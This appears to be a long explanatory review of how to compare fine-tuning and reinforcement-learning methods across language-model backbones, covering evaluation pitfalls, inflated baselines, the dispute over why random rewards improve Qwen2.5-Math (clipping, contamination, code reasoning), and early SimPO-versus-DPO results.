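The backbones should be at the same training stage, because an instruction-tuned model has already learned some of what post-training teaches. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small coding models to fill gaps in source code without inventing functions or variables that don't exist. They used the same 100,000 examples and hyperparameters on three backbones, and changed only the markers that show each model where the gap is. But their Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was the instruction-tuned version, while StarCoder2-7B and CodeLlama-7B were base models. If Qwen gains more or less than the others, the cause could be its model family or its training stage. Also testing the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would help separate the two.

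Thinking mode can cause the same problem. Many recent models can either answer immediately or write out a long chain of reasoning first. If a team trains one backbone with thinking on and another with it off, two successes show that the recipe works in both settings, but a difference between the gains could come from either the mode or the model family. Ma and Anand avoided this by turning off Qwen's thinking mode, since the Llama models they used have no such switch.

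Even with the same family and stage, two runs can start from different levels of skill. Reinforcement learning had similar benefits on Llama (2.75 points) and Qwen (2.1 points), but the Llama run started from a model trained on 250 depth-2 examples and the Qwen run from one trained on 100. When the Qwen run started from a model trained on 250 examples, the benefit was at most 1.2 points and not statistically significant.

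The team can't always match both the training data and the starting score. The Llama model started at 22.65 percent, close to the weaker Qwen model's 20.4 percent and well below the stronger one's 35.2 percent. Ma and Anand found that reinforcement learning helped less as the starting model improved, so their comparison at similar starting scores is defensible. A comparison with equal data tests something slightly different, and ideally a paper would report both.

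### Training data that came from another model

Human-written data can stay the same across backbones. Erfanian and colleagues used real developers' code as the correct answers, so none of those answers came from their three models. Data that the first backbone wrote or helped select is harder to reuse.

Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built *AeroTherm-GPT*, a system that writes simulation code for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. It combines supervised fine-tuning, DPO, document retrieval and a loop that checks and repairs the code. They collected the preference pairs for DPO from attempts by Llama-3-70B, then reused them to train five other models, including two Qwen3.5 models and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They acknowledge that this "may introduce a mild distribution mismatch" and that collecting new attempts from each model would reduce it.

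The mismatch arises because DPO makes one answer more probable relative to another. If a backbone would almost never write either answer, training on that pair may have little effect on the answers it does write. The pairs also contain the first model's mistakes. Suppose Llama often forgets to convert units, while Qwen converts them correctly but chooses time steps that are too long. Pairs from Llama would train Qwen to avoid a mistake it rarely makes, and would not teach it to choose shorter time steps.

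When supervised fine-tuning trains a model on another model's answers, some of the training goes into imitating unfamiliar wording and habits. A backbone that already writes in a similar way has less of this to learn, so the same dataset can be easier for one model family than for another.

The borrowed pairs don't seem to have done serious harm. The best of the five models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, passed all the checks on 92.4 percent of tasks, against 88.7 percent for the Llama model that supplied the pairs. But those scores also reflect the fine-tuning, retrieval and repair loop, so they don't isolate DPO. Qiao and colleagues measured DPO's contribution on the smaller Qwen-3-8B, where it added 11.2 points, close to the 11.5 it added on Llama-3-70B. The direct test would be to collect new pairs from one of the five models and retrain it on them.

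Selecting data with a model creates a similar choice. Li and colleagues count a question as easy if the base model answers it correctly in more than half of ten attempts, and they include short answers in the training data only for easy questions. Repeating this step with Llama would change the dataset, while reusing Qwen's labels would teach Llama to give short answers to some questions it can't yet solve. A test of the complete recipe should repeat the selection, but a test of only the learning algorithm can keep the dataset fixed, provided both arms use it.

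Within a backbone, the method and the baseline should process the same number of prompts and sampled answers, or use the same GPU time if one needs more compute per update. For backbones of similar size, using the same number of prompts and updates is a reasonable default, although one that learns more slowly may need longer training. Checkpoints saved during training can show whether a method failed on the second backbone or had not finished learning.

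### How far evaluation settings move a score

*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores change when the model stays the same. Its main experiments used four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The tests were AIME, a US mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each score was an average over 64 attempts per question.

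| Change in the evaluation | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None (an identical repeat) | Up to 1.4 points |
| Instruction before or after the question | Under 2 points |
| One GPU or two sharing the model | Under 2 points |
| Version of the AIME questions, with or without descriptions of figures | Up to 3.9 points |
| Order of options and position of the correct answer in GPQA Diamond | Mostly over 5 points |

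Some evaluation programs always put the correct answer first, and the models scored higher when it was in that position. If a team evaluates its trained model with such a program but takes the baseline's score from a paper that shuffled the options, it could report a 5-point gain even if the training had no effect.

Single runs varied far more than these averages. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores for one pass through the test ranged from 20.0 percent (6 correct answers) to 43.3 percent (13 correct).

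The method and its baseline should match on all of these settings when they use the same backbone. The best decoding settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, can differ between backbones. Zhu and colleagues used the values each developer recommended. It is also fair to choose the temperature for every arm on validation data, since training can change which temperature works best.

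The scoring rule can matter more than any of this. Erfanian and colleagues tested their models on Delulu, a benchmark of 1,950 gaps in code, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the original exactly, so a model that filled the gap correctly but kept writing got no credit. They also scored the outputs after cutting each one to the number of lines in the correct answer. The gains below compare each fine-tuned model with its backbone before fine-tuning.

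| Backbone | Gain with the full output | Gain after cutting the output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | +18.8 | +13.0 |
| StarCoder2-7B | +15.4 | +11.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | +35.1 | +12.6 |

CodeLlama appears to gain 16 points more than Qwen when the full output is scored, but the difference disappears when the output is cut to the right length. Much of CodeLlama's extra gain came from learning when to stop, which is useful in an autocomplete tool but is not the same as inventing fewer functions. Cutting the output somewhat favors the untrained models, because the right length isn't available in advance in a real tool.

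On the code-block part of another benchmark, SAFIM, fine-tuning improves all three models' scores when the full output counts, but after the cut each model scores between 2.9 and 9.4 points higher without fine-tuning. Erfanian and colleagues write that the fine-tuned models still win on every test after the cut, but their figures for this part don't support that.

A baseline far below chance also suggests a scoring problem. Li and colleagues report that untrained LLaMA3-8B scored 0.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score roughly 10 percent. The scoring program most likely could not find an answer in nearly all of the outputs. Training with GRPO raised the score to 34.6 percent, but an unknown part of the increase comes from learning the answer format. The comparison between ADaPT and GRPO is safer because both trained models had learned the format.

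### What happened when researchers rechecked published gains

Low baselines have affected some widely read results. In a 2025 post titled *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They included a paper on training with a single example, three that rewarded a model for its own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*. Most reported scores for the untrained models well below those in Qwen's official releases or in standardized evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated.

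Chandak and colleagues argue that the same improvements were available without any training, by using the correct prompt format, a better program for extracting the answer from the output, the recommended temperature, and a few worked examples in the prompt. Their criticism applies to gains over the untrained model, but less to a comparison of two rewards on the same backbone, where both trained models go through the same evaluation.

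*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that many of a wider set of results did not hold up under careful re-evaluation. It tested every model with the same decoding settings and number of attempts, using several seeds. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, several prominent gains shrank or disappeared under these conditions. *A Sober Look* and the post are not fully independent, since Ameya Prabhu worked on both and the post uses the earlier paper's scores as one of its references.

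*The Hidden Costs* also describes a simpler mismatch, in which researchers give the trained model more attempts per question than the base model. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a question on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 10 percent and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. Comparing a base model's pass@1 with a trained model's pass@16 could therefore show a large gain even if training had changed nothing.

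The problem also occurs outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) compares the seven papers with a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim of machine learning for partial differential equations. The review found that of 76 papers that claimed to be faster than standard numerical methods, 60 underreported how well those methods performed.

Readers can rarely correct for such differences afterward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how reinforcement learning assigns credit to the steps in a model's answer, audited 42 papers but did not rank their methods because the base models, data, budgets and scoring rules differed too much. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents and related settings reported repeated training runs.

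A badly measured baseline can distort a cross-backbone replication in two ways. If the scoring program misreads one untrained model's outputs more often than the other's, it creates a false interaction between method and backbone, as with CodeLlama. If it misreads both models' outputs, the method appears to work on both, and the second backbone seems to confirm a gain that better scoring would have removed.

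### Checklist for a second backbone

- **Tuning:** Did the method and the baseline get equal tuning budgets on each backbone, and did the team choose the settings on validation data?
- **Starting point:** Are both backbones at the same training stage and in the same thinking mode, and how do their starting scores compare?
- **Prompts:** Does each backbone use a suitable chat template, with the same one for every arm?
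- **Data:** Did the first backbone write, rank or filter any of the training data for the second?
- **Compute:** Did both arms see the same number of prompts and sampled answers, and did the length limit cut off more answers on one backbone?
- **Scoring:** Did the trained and untrained models get the same questions, option order, number of attempts and answer-reading program?
- **Baseline:** Is the untrained score close to the developer's published figure, and how many outputs could the program not read?

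## Random rewards that raised scores on Qwen but rarely on Llama or OLMo

*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven papers whose baselines Chandak and colleagues questioned, and it remains the best-known example of a training result that depends on which model is trained. Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with five rewards, some useless by design, then repeated the runs on nine other models. They released the paper in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

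### Five rewards on one Qwen model

Every run used GRPO on problems from DeepScaleR, a public set of competition mathematics questions. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems, and a program gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by a rule that differed between runs. The gains below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4 percent on it before training.

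| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | it is correct | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | it matches a common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it puts anything at all in the box for the final answer | +13.8 |

Shao and colleagues created the majority-vote labels by having the untrained model answer each question 64 times and taking the most common answer. For the incorrect labels, they kept only the questions where that answer was wrong and rewarded the model for giving it. The incorrect-label arm therefore differed in both its reward and its questions, which were probably harder.

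The coin-flip run is easier to interpret because it used the full set of questions. It raised the model's score from 49.4 to 70.8 percent, while rewards based on true answers raised it to 78.5. Only 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain from true answers depended on rewarding correct answers instead of arbitrary ones. On 500 questions, that difference is nearly three unpaired standard errors, so the true answers probably helped more. The 2-point gap between true answers and the majority vote could easily be chance.

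Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001 all eventually produced similar gains, of roughly 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 groups in a step contains a rewarded answer, and the others give GRPO no learning signal. With a probability of zero, the model did not change, as expected.

The gains were much smaller on a newer test. On the 2024 AIME, the coin flip and the incorrect labels each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true answers. On the 2025 AIME, which was released after all the models in the study, the four other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true answers did clearly better. A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so these figures are noisy, but it is suspicious that the coin flip helped mainly on older questions.

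### The same rewards on nine other backbones

Shao and colleagues tested the rewards on four Qwen models, four Llama models and two versions of OLMo 2 7B. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained from every reward, though the coin-flip reward took more than 100 steps to help the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from every reward except the coin flip. The most surprising result, that a coin-flip reward can raise scores, therefore applies more to Qwen2.5-Math than to Qwen models in general.

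OLMo2-7B scored 9.0 percent before training, and only rewards based on true answers raised its score significantly. The same was true of OLMo2-7B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version that started at 21.4 percent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8 percent, gained from the informative rewards but not from the spurious ones. Spurious rewards generally left the non-Qwen models roughly unchanged or made them worse.

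These runs reused the settings from Qwen2.5-Math, which could have put the other models at a disadvantage. But OLMo learned from true answers under those settings, so they could at least work for OLMo. Starting scores don't explain the pattern either. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 36.2 percent, almost level with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gained from rewards that did not help Llama.

Gains also depended on a model's training stage. Shao and colleagues tested three models that had already undergone reinforcement learning: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Almost no reward improved any of them much, and the two Qwen models gained little even from rewards based on the true answers. A team that used one of these as its second model might wrongly conclude that a good reward does not carry over.

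### Retesting two published methods

Several papers reported large gains on Qwen from weak rewards of this kind. Shao and colleagues retested two of the methods on all ten backbones. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the test questions without their answers and rewards it for agreeing with its own majority vote. One-shot reinforcement learning trains on a single problem with a correct answer. Both methods consistently improved the Qwen models, matching the gains from training on true answers, but with few exceptions they failed on Llama and OLMo.

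The retests give reason to doubt that the two methods' gains carry over to other base models, but they do not settle the question. For TTRL, Shao and colleagues used the original code and hyperparameters and could not run a wide search for better settings on the new models. For the one-shot method, they trained every model on the same problem, although the method's developers suggest that different models may need different problems. They also left out a term in the original loss that encourages varied answers.

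That omission may have lowered the scores considerably, even on Qwen. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.6 percent on MATH-500 before training and 54.8 percent after their one-shot run, a gain of 13.2 points. The checkpoint that the method's developers released scored 71.2 percent in the same evaluation, a gain of 29.6 points. If a change of setup can remove more than half of the gain on a Qwen model, it could plausibly hide a modest gain on Llama.

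In the version of their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Shao and colleagues recommend testing new reinforcement-learning methods on diverse model families and running spurious rewards as a routine control.

### Reasoning in code without running it

To explain why random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math better at mathematics, Shao and colleagues looked for something it did before training that the other models did not. They found that 65 percent of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it had no way to run the code.

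In one example, the model has to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It writes a short program, makes up the program's output, 10.816653826391969, and gives the final answer as 3√13. The program, the output and the answer are all correct. Shao and colleagues call this habit code reasoning, and it was associated with very different accuracy on different models.

| Backbone, before training | Answers with Python | Correct with Python | Correct without |
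|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The other models checked, including OLMo2-7B and the Llama models, wrote no code. The last figure for OLMo2-7B-SFT is very rough because it comes from only about ten answers.

During training with weak or spurious rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code rose to around 90 percent or more, and accuracy rose with it. With coin-flip rewards, the share eventually reached 95.6 percent. When rewards were based on true answers, the share also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. This suggests the model learned something from true rewards that it didn't learn from coin-flip rewards.

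More frequent use of code cannot explain the whole gain. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had used code on every problem and kept its 60.9 percent accuracy with code, it would have gained 11.5 points, about half the gain from the coin-flip reward. Even that would require code to work equally well on the problems the model had been solving in words.

Several further experiments tested whether code caused the gains:

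- **Asking for code:** Shao and colleagues made each answer begin "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this added 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 24.2 for the 1.5B version. It cost Qwen2.5-7B 19.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 21.6.
- **Rewarding code:** When any answer containing the word "python" earned a reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in over 99 percent of answers within 20 steps, and its score rose. Other models improved little.
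- **Forbidding code:** When answers with code could not earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect labels still helped as much as before on MATH-500, though less on harder tests.

The last result means that another habit must also have contributed, possibly Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to get stuck repeating itself. A reward for merely avoiding repetition also raised its scores, but helped the other models little or not at all.

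OLMo2-7B-SFT shows the same process in reverse. The format reward and the incorrect labels made it worse, but when Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from answers with code, it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively. So a reward that ignores correctness can help a model outside the Qwen family if it suppresses a behavior that lowers the model's scores. This supports the general explanation better than the Qwen results alone do, because the explanation predicts which reward will work on a different model.

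### How a coin flip can push in one direction

Unlike the format reward and the incorrect labels, a coin-flip reward does not depend on what the model writes. Its advantages average zero, so its effects on any token's probability should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining imbalance to GRPO's clip, which limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability.

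In these runs the model wrote 1,024 answers at a time and GRPO made eight updates from them before collecting new ones. For each token, the algorithm tracks:

ratio = probability now ÷ probability when the model wrote the answer

It then maximizes the smaller of two quantities, ratio × advantage and clipped ratio × advantage, where the clipped ratio cannot leave the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, that range is 0.8 to 1.2. Outside it, some updates lose their effect:

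| Token's ratio | If the advantage is positive | If the advantage is negative | Average push from a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Probability rises | No effect | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Probability rises | Probability falls | None |
| Above 1.2 | No effect | Probability falls | Down |

The clip therefore tends to push a token's probability back when it has moved too far. The probability can still leave the clipping range, because a single large update can overshoot and training on other tokens can also shift this token's probability.

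Clipping affects rare and common tokens differently because its range is proportional to a token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.02 leaves the range once it passes 0.024, and from then on it is pushed down on average. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02, which is impossible, so it is never pushed down this way, but the clip still pushes it back up if it falls below 0.68. Over hundreds of steps, this would make common choices more common. In Qwen2.5-Math, writing code is a common choice that usually leads to a correct answer. The same bias should act on Llama, which has no similarly useful tendency for it to strengthen.

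Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the clip's influence in three ways. One was to delete the clip from the loss. The other two each changed a batch size so that GRPO made only one update from each set of answers, which keeps every ratio at exactly 1, so the clip never applies. Coin-flip rewards added about 21 points with the clip but gave no reliable gain without it. The average probability of the model's tokens rose with the clip and stayed roughly flat without it.

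That supports the explanation but doesn't quite prove it. The runs with changed batch sizes made an eighth as many updates, so their scores may have stayed flat partly because they trained less. Deleting the clip from the loss avoids that problem, but those runs were erratic, and some seeds still ended with high scores. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the 2026 revision, they more confidently present the clip as the explanation and code reasoning as a case study of what the clip amplifies.

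### Had Qwen seen the test?

Another explanation, proposed in July 2025, is that Qwen may have seen MATH-500 in pretraining and partly memorized the answers. Training could then raise its score by making it reproduce them more reliably, whatever the reward.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the main result. Rewards based on coin flips or incorrect labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score or lowered it. They then gave models without this reward training the first part of each test problem and checked whether the models could complete the text. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B generated the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and answered it correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question.

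This table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60 percent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC, another US competition | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the cut-off MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. Shao and colleagues, using different prompts, reported a lower score of 49.4 percent for Qwen on the complete problems. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were new, Qwen correctly answered only 2 percent of the cut-off problems.

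These figures are hard to explain without contamination. The older tests are compromised for Qwen2.5, and Wu and colleagues found similar signs in Qwen3. But contamination alone doesn't establish that recall produced the gains from spurious rewards, so they tried to test that separately.

### Training on arithmetic nobody had seen

Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate RandomCalculation, a set of random arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorized. The expressions are built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, once with expressions of five steps and once with ten.

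The answers often run to many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

If the true value is 100 and the model answers 100.5, the error is 0.5 and the relative error is 0.005, so the reward is about 0.75.

Correct rewards steadily improved the model until it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most marginal gains, which faded as the problems went from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards work on Qwen because of contamination, not strong mathematical ability.

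The arithmetic test, RandomCalculation, is cleaner than MATH-500, but the two also differ in ways unrelated to memorization. Most MATH-500 problems require choosing a method, and a model can gain a lot by switching to a better one. RandomCalculation mainly requires accurate arithmetic. Writing a program that nobody runs is unlikely to help much with ten steps of long decimals, so the code explanation also predicts little gain from random rewards on this test. New word problems in the style of MATH-500 would have distinguished between the two explanations better.

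Wu and colleagues offer other evidence for recall. They compared Qwen's answers before and after training on coin-flip rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. If training mainly brings out remembered solutions, the text should change little, as it did on MATH-500. But this again compares two very different kinds of problem.

The two groups disagree more about what the algorithm strengthens than about the algorithm itself. Wu and colleagues accept the clipping explanation and borrow its equations, but in their account the highly probable tokens belong to memorized answers. On ten-step arithmetic, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5. Small updates rarely move it outside its clipping range of 0.4 to 0.6, so clipping has little effect.

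Recall and code reasoning may also have a common source. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered benchmark questions correctly when they changed the numbers, which rote memory of the answers would not explain. When they told the same problem as a different story, it stopped using code. Nathan Lambert, a coauthor, suggested in Interconnects that Qwen may have trained on the benchmark's questions with different numbers, paired with solutions that involved code. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues saw Python in some of the solutions that Qwen wrote from partial questions. If Lambert is right, the useful habit of using code comes partly from contamination, and recall and code reasoning are not competing explanations for the gain.

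### How much a better prompt recovers

The chat template alone explains part of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much worse on MATH-500 when prompted with the official chat template than with plain text. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B adapting to the template, which only brought it back to the score it had with plain text before training.

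Shao and colleagues had seen how sensitive it was. They tested untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts:

| Prompt | Score | Answers the program could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| A paragraph of placeholder Latin | 68.8% | 84.1% |

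The best prompt was meaningless filler text of the kind used in page mockups. Readable formatting isn't the main reason the filler text worked, since the prompt that produced the most readable answers scored 7 points lower.

Chandak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. Compared with the placeholder text prompt, the coin-flip reward's 70.8 percent is a gain of 2 points, and the true-answer reward's 78.5 percent is a gain of 9.7. This is a harsh standard, because Shao and colleagues report that other arbitrary prompts did not always help, and nobody would have chosen this one in advance. Still, measuring from the default prompt exaggerated the gain from every reward, and proportionally the most for the coin flip.

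The answer format can also affect training. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, found that reasoning was more stable when the training prompts matched the base model's earlier training data, including the boxed format it normally uses for final answers.

### When other teams flipped the coin

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, in the 2025 post *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, used random rewards to test the training algorithms. When a coin flip decides the reward, no answer is better than any other, so an algorithm that follows the reward faithfully should leave the average score unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which have no clip, kept the score flat under random rewards and raised it under true ones. GRPO and PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO's clip comes, could change the score a lot under random rewards, but not in a consistent direction.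 GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

They also reduced the problem to a choice between two options with equal average reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever option was more probable at the start, while a plain policy-gradient method did not. This supports Shao and colleagues' claim that GRPO favors behavior that is already likely, and contamination can't explain the result because the test used no language model. The test doesn't isolate clipping as the cause, since GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation.

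In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues challenged the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They matched the main training settings of Shao and colleagues and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without the clip. Their results were nearly the opposite of those Shao and colleagues had reported.

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
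|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Coin flip with the clip | +21.4 points | Up on one seed, down on another | Sometimes a decline |
| Coin flip without a clip | No reliable gain, though some runs rose | Flat (RLOO and REBEL) | Often a gain |

The results of Oertell and colleagues are easier to reconcile. Their learning rate was a fifth as high and they cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so their runs may not have gone far enough in a consistent direction. The other conflict is harder to explain because the settings were so close. Chen and colleagues point to the prompt, writing that Shao and colleagues left out the instruction to box the final answer. But Shao and colleagues describe using Qwen's default prompt, which contains that instruction. The two teams also used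 different training software, and small differences in implementation could matter. The seeds could matter too, because the unclipped runs varied so much in both studies.

### Is the clip too rare to matter?

Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that the clip can't supply a meaningful training signal. In their Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, the clip never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculate that, with their settings, the ordinary part of the signal is at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction to it.

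The ratio of 17 is not enough to support that conclusion, because it compares only the sizes of the two parts, not how consistent they are. When rewards are set by a coin flip, the ordinary part is noise that points in a different direction each time, so much of it cancels over many updates, while a small push that always favors common tokens adds up.

Both teams find that the clip concentrates the model's output. Chen and colleagues saw this as a fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are, and found that training without the clip can increase entropy. Shao and colleagues saw it as a rise in token probabilities. The teams disagree about whether concentrating on existing behavior caused the higher scores. Chen and colleagues saw scores improve both when entropy rose and when it fell, which counts against a simple link between the two. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B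 on past AIME problems, a harder setting, entropy fell without any real improvement in scores.

Their alternative is that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct. With true rewards, the correct answers' rewards exceed the group average by a total of 4. A coin flip loses some of that total by rewarding wrong answers and ignoring right ones, and the expected loss is:

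expected loss = correct answers × wrong answers ÷ all answers

Multiply the number of correct answers by the number of incorrect ones and divide by the total, and the result is 4 for 8 correct answers out of 16 (8 × 8 ÷ 16), but only 1.75 for 14 out of 16 (14 × 2 ÷ 16). Chen and colleagues therefore argue that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model.

But with 14 correct answers, the total under true rewards is also only 1.75. The same formula gives both quantities, so a coin flip removes the whole signal on average for both weak and strong models. The variation around that average is smaller for strong models, which may well explain why their scores fluctuate less during training, but it doesn't explain why the scores go up.

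### Gains on Llama and QwQ

Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also help models other than Qwen-Math, which they say overturns the view that only possibly contaminated Qwen-Math models gain from them. Their Llama model was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama on R1's outputs. Without the clip, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, then collapsed when training became unstable around step 150. The model also improved with the clip.

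This is an exception to the earlier pattern, but a narrow one, because DeepSeek's fine-tuning had already changed how the Llama model reasons. Chen and colleagues accept that base Llama models get worse under random rewards. Their other example, QwQ-32B, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so it doesn't show the effect in another developer's models. The results fit the idea that a model's existing behavior affects how it responds to random rewards, whichever stage of training produced that behavior.

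These results are less clear evidence about contamination. Chen and colleagues note that both the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B show contamination on MATH-500, so that model's gain can't show that random rewards work without contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more informative because it may be contaminated too, yet it did not achieve similar gains in their runs, so contamination is probably not enough by itself. That result conflicts with Shao and colleagues' finding that the same model improved slowly with coin-flip rewards.

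The limit on answer length is another possible factor. Chen and colleagues limited R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 8,192 tokens per answer, and models trained on R1's outputs tend to write long answers. If the limit cut off some of its answers before training, and training then shortened them, the score could rise without any improvement in mathematics.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that particular layers of the network switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers after training with spurious rewards. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. A question that the model newly solved by writing code would also meet this definition. The experiments can locate a change in the network, but this way of choosing questions assumes that the change is recall.

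*Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposes a more general predictor, the model's ability to do the task before training, which it measures with pass@k. This could help explain why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded differently despite nearly equal scores, since a bad prompt can hide ability that repeated attempts reveal. But on a contaminated test, a model can also score well on pass@k by remembering the answer in one of its attempts.

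Resolving the dispute over clipping requires a replication with many seeds, in which both arms use the same code, prompt and number of updates. To test whether the gains come from memory, researchers would need new problems that resemble MATH-500 in style and difficulty. If coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the new problems as much as on the original test, recall of the test questions could not be the main cause. If the gain disappeared even though the model still switched to code and code still worked better than words, that would be evidence against the code explanation.

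## How the size of a gain and the ranking of methods change with the backbone

Coin-flip rewards are an extreme case, because nobody designed them to work. But sensible methods can also behave differently on a new backbone, in three ways:

- The gain keeps its sign but changes size, as in the invented example, where it was 8 points on backbone A and 2 on B.
- The gain vanishes or reverses.
- The ranking of competing methods changes.

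The ranking of methods can change with the backbone even if every method still helps. Suppose the old method adds 8 points to untrained backbone A and the new one adds 16, while on B the old method adds 10 and the new one adds 6. A team using B should choose the old method.

### SimPO's first tests on Mistral and Llama

SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, has gone through more of these comparisons than most methods. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed DPO in two ways. They removed the frozen reference copy of the model and scored each answer by the average log probability of its tokens:

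score = β × log probability of the answer ÷ number of tokens

They also added a target margin, γ, so that training pushes the better answer's score above the worse one's by at least γ. They set β and γ before training.

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each family they used a base model, which they first fine-tuned on public chat data, and the developer's instruction-tuned version. They measured chat quality mainly with AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard (500 harder, technical questions). In both benchmarks, GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the model's answer beats one from a fixed GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval win rates below are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

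| Backbone | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO's lead | SimPO's lead, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | +6.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8 | 32.1 | +5.3 | +4.7 |
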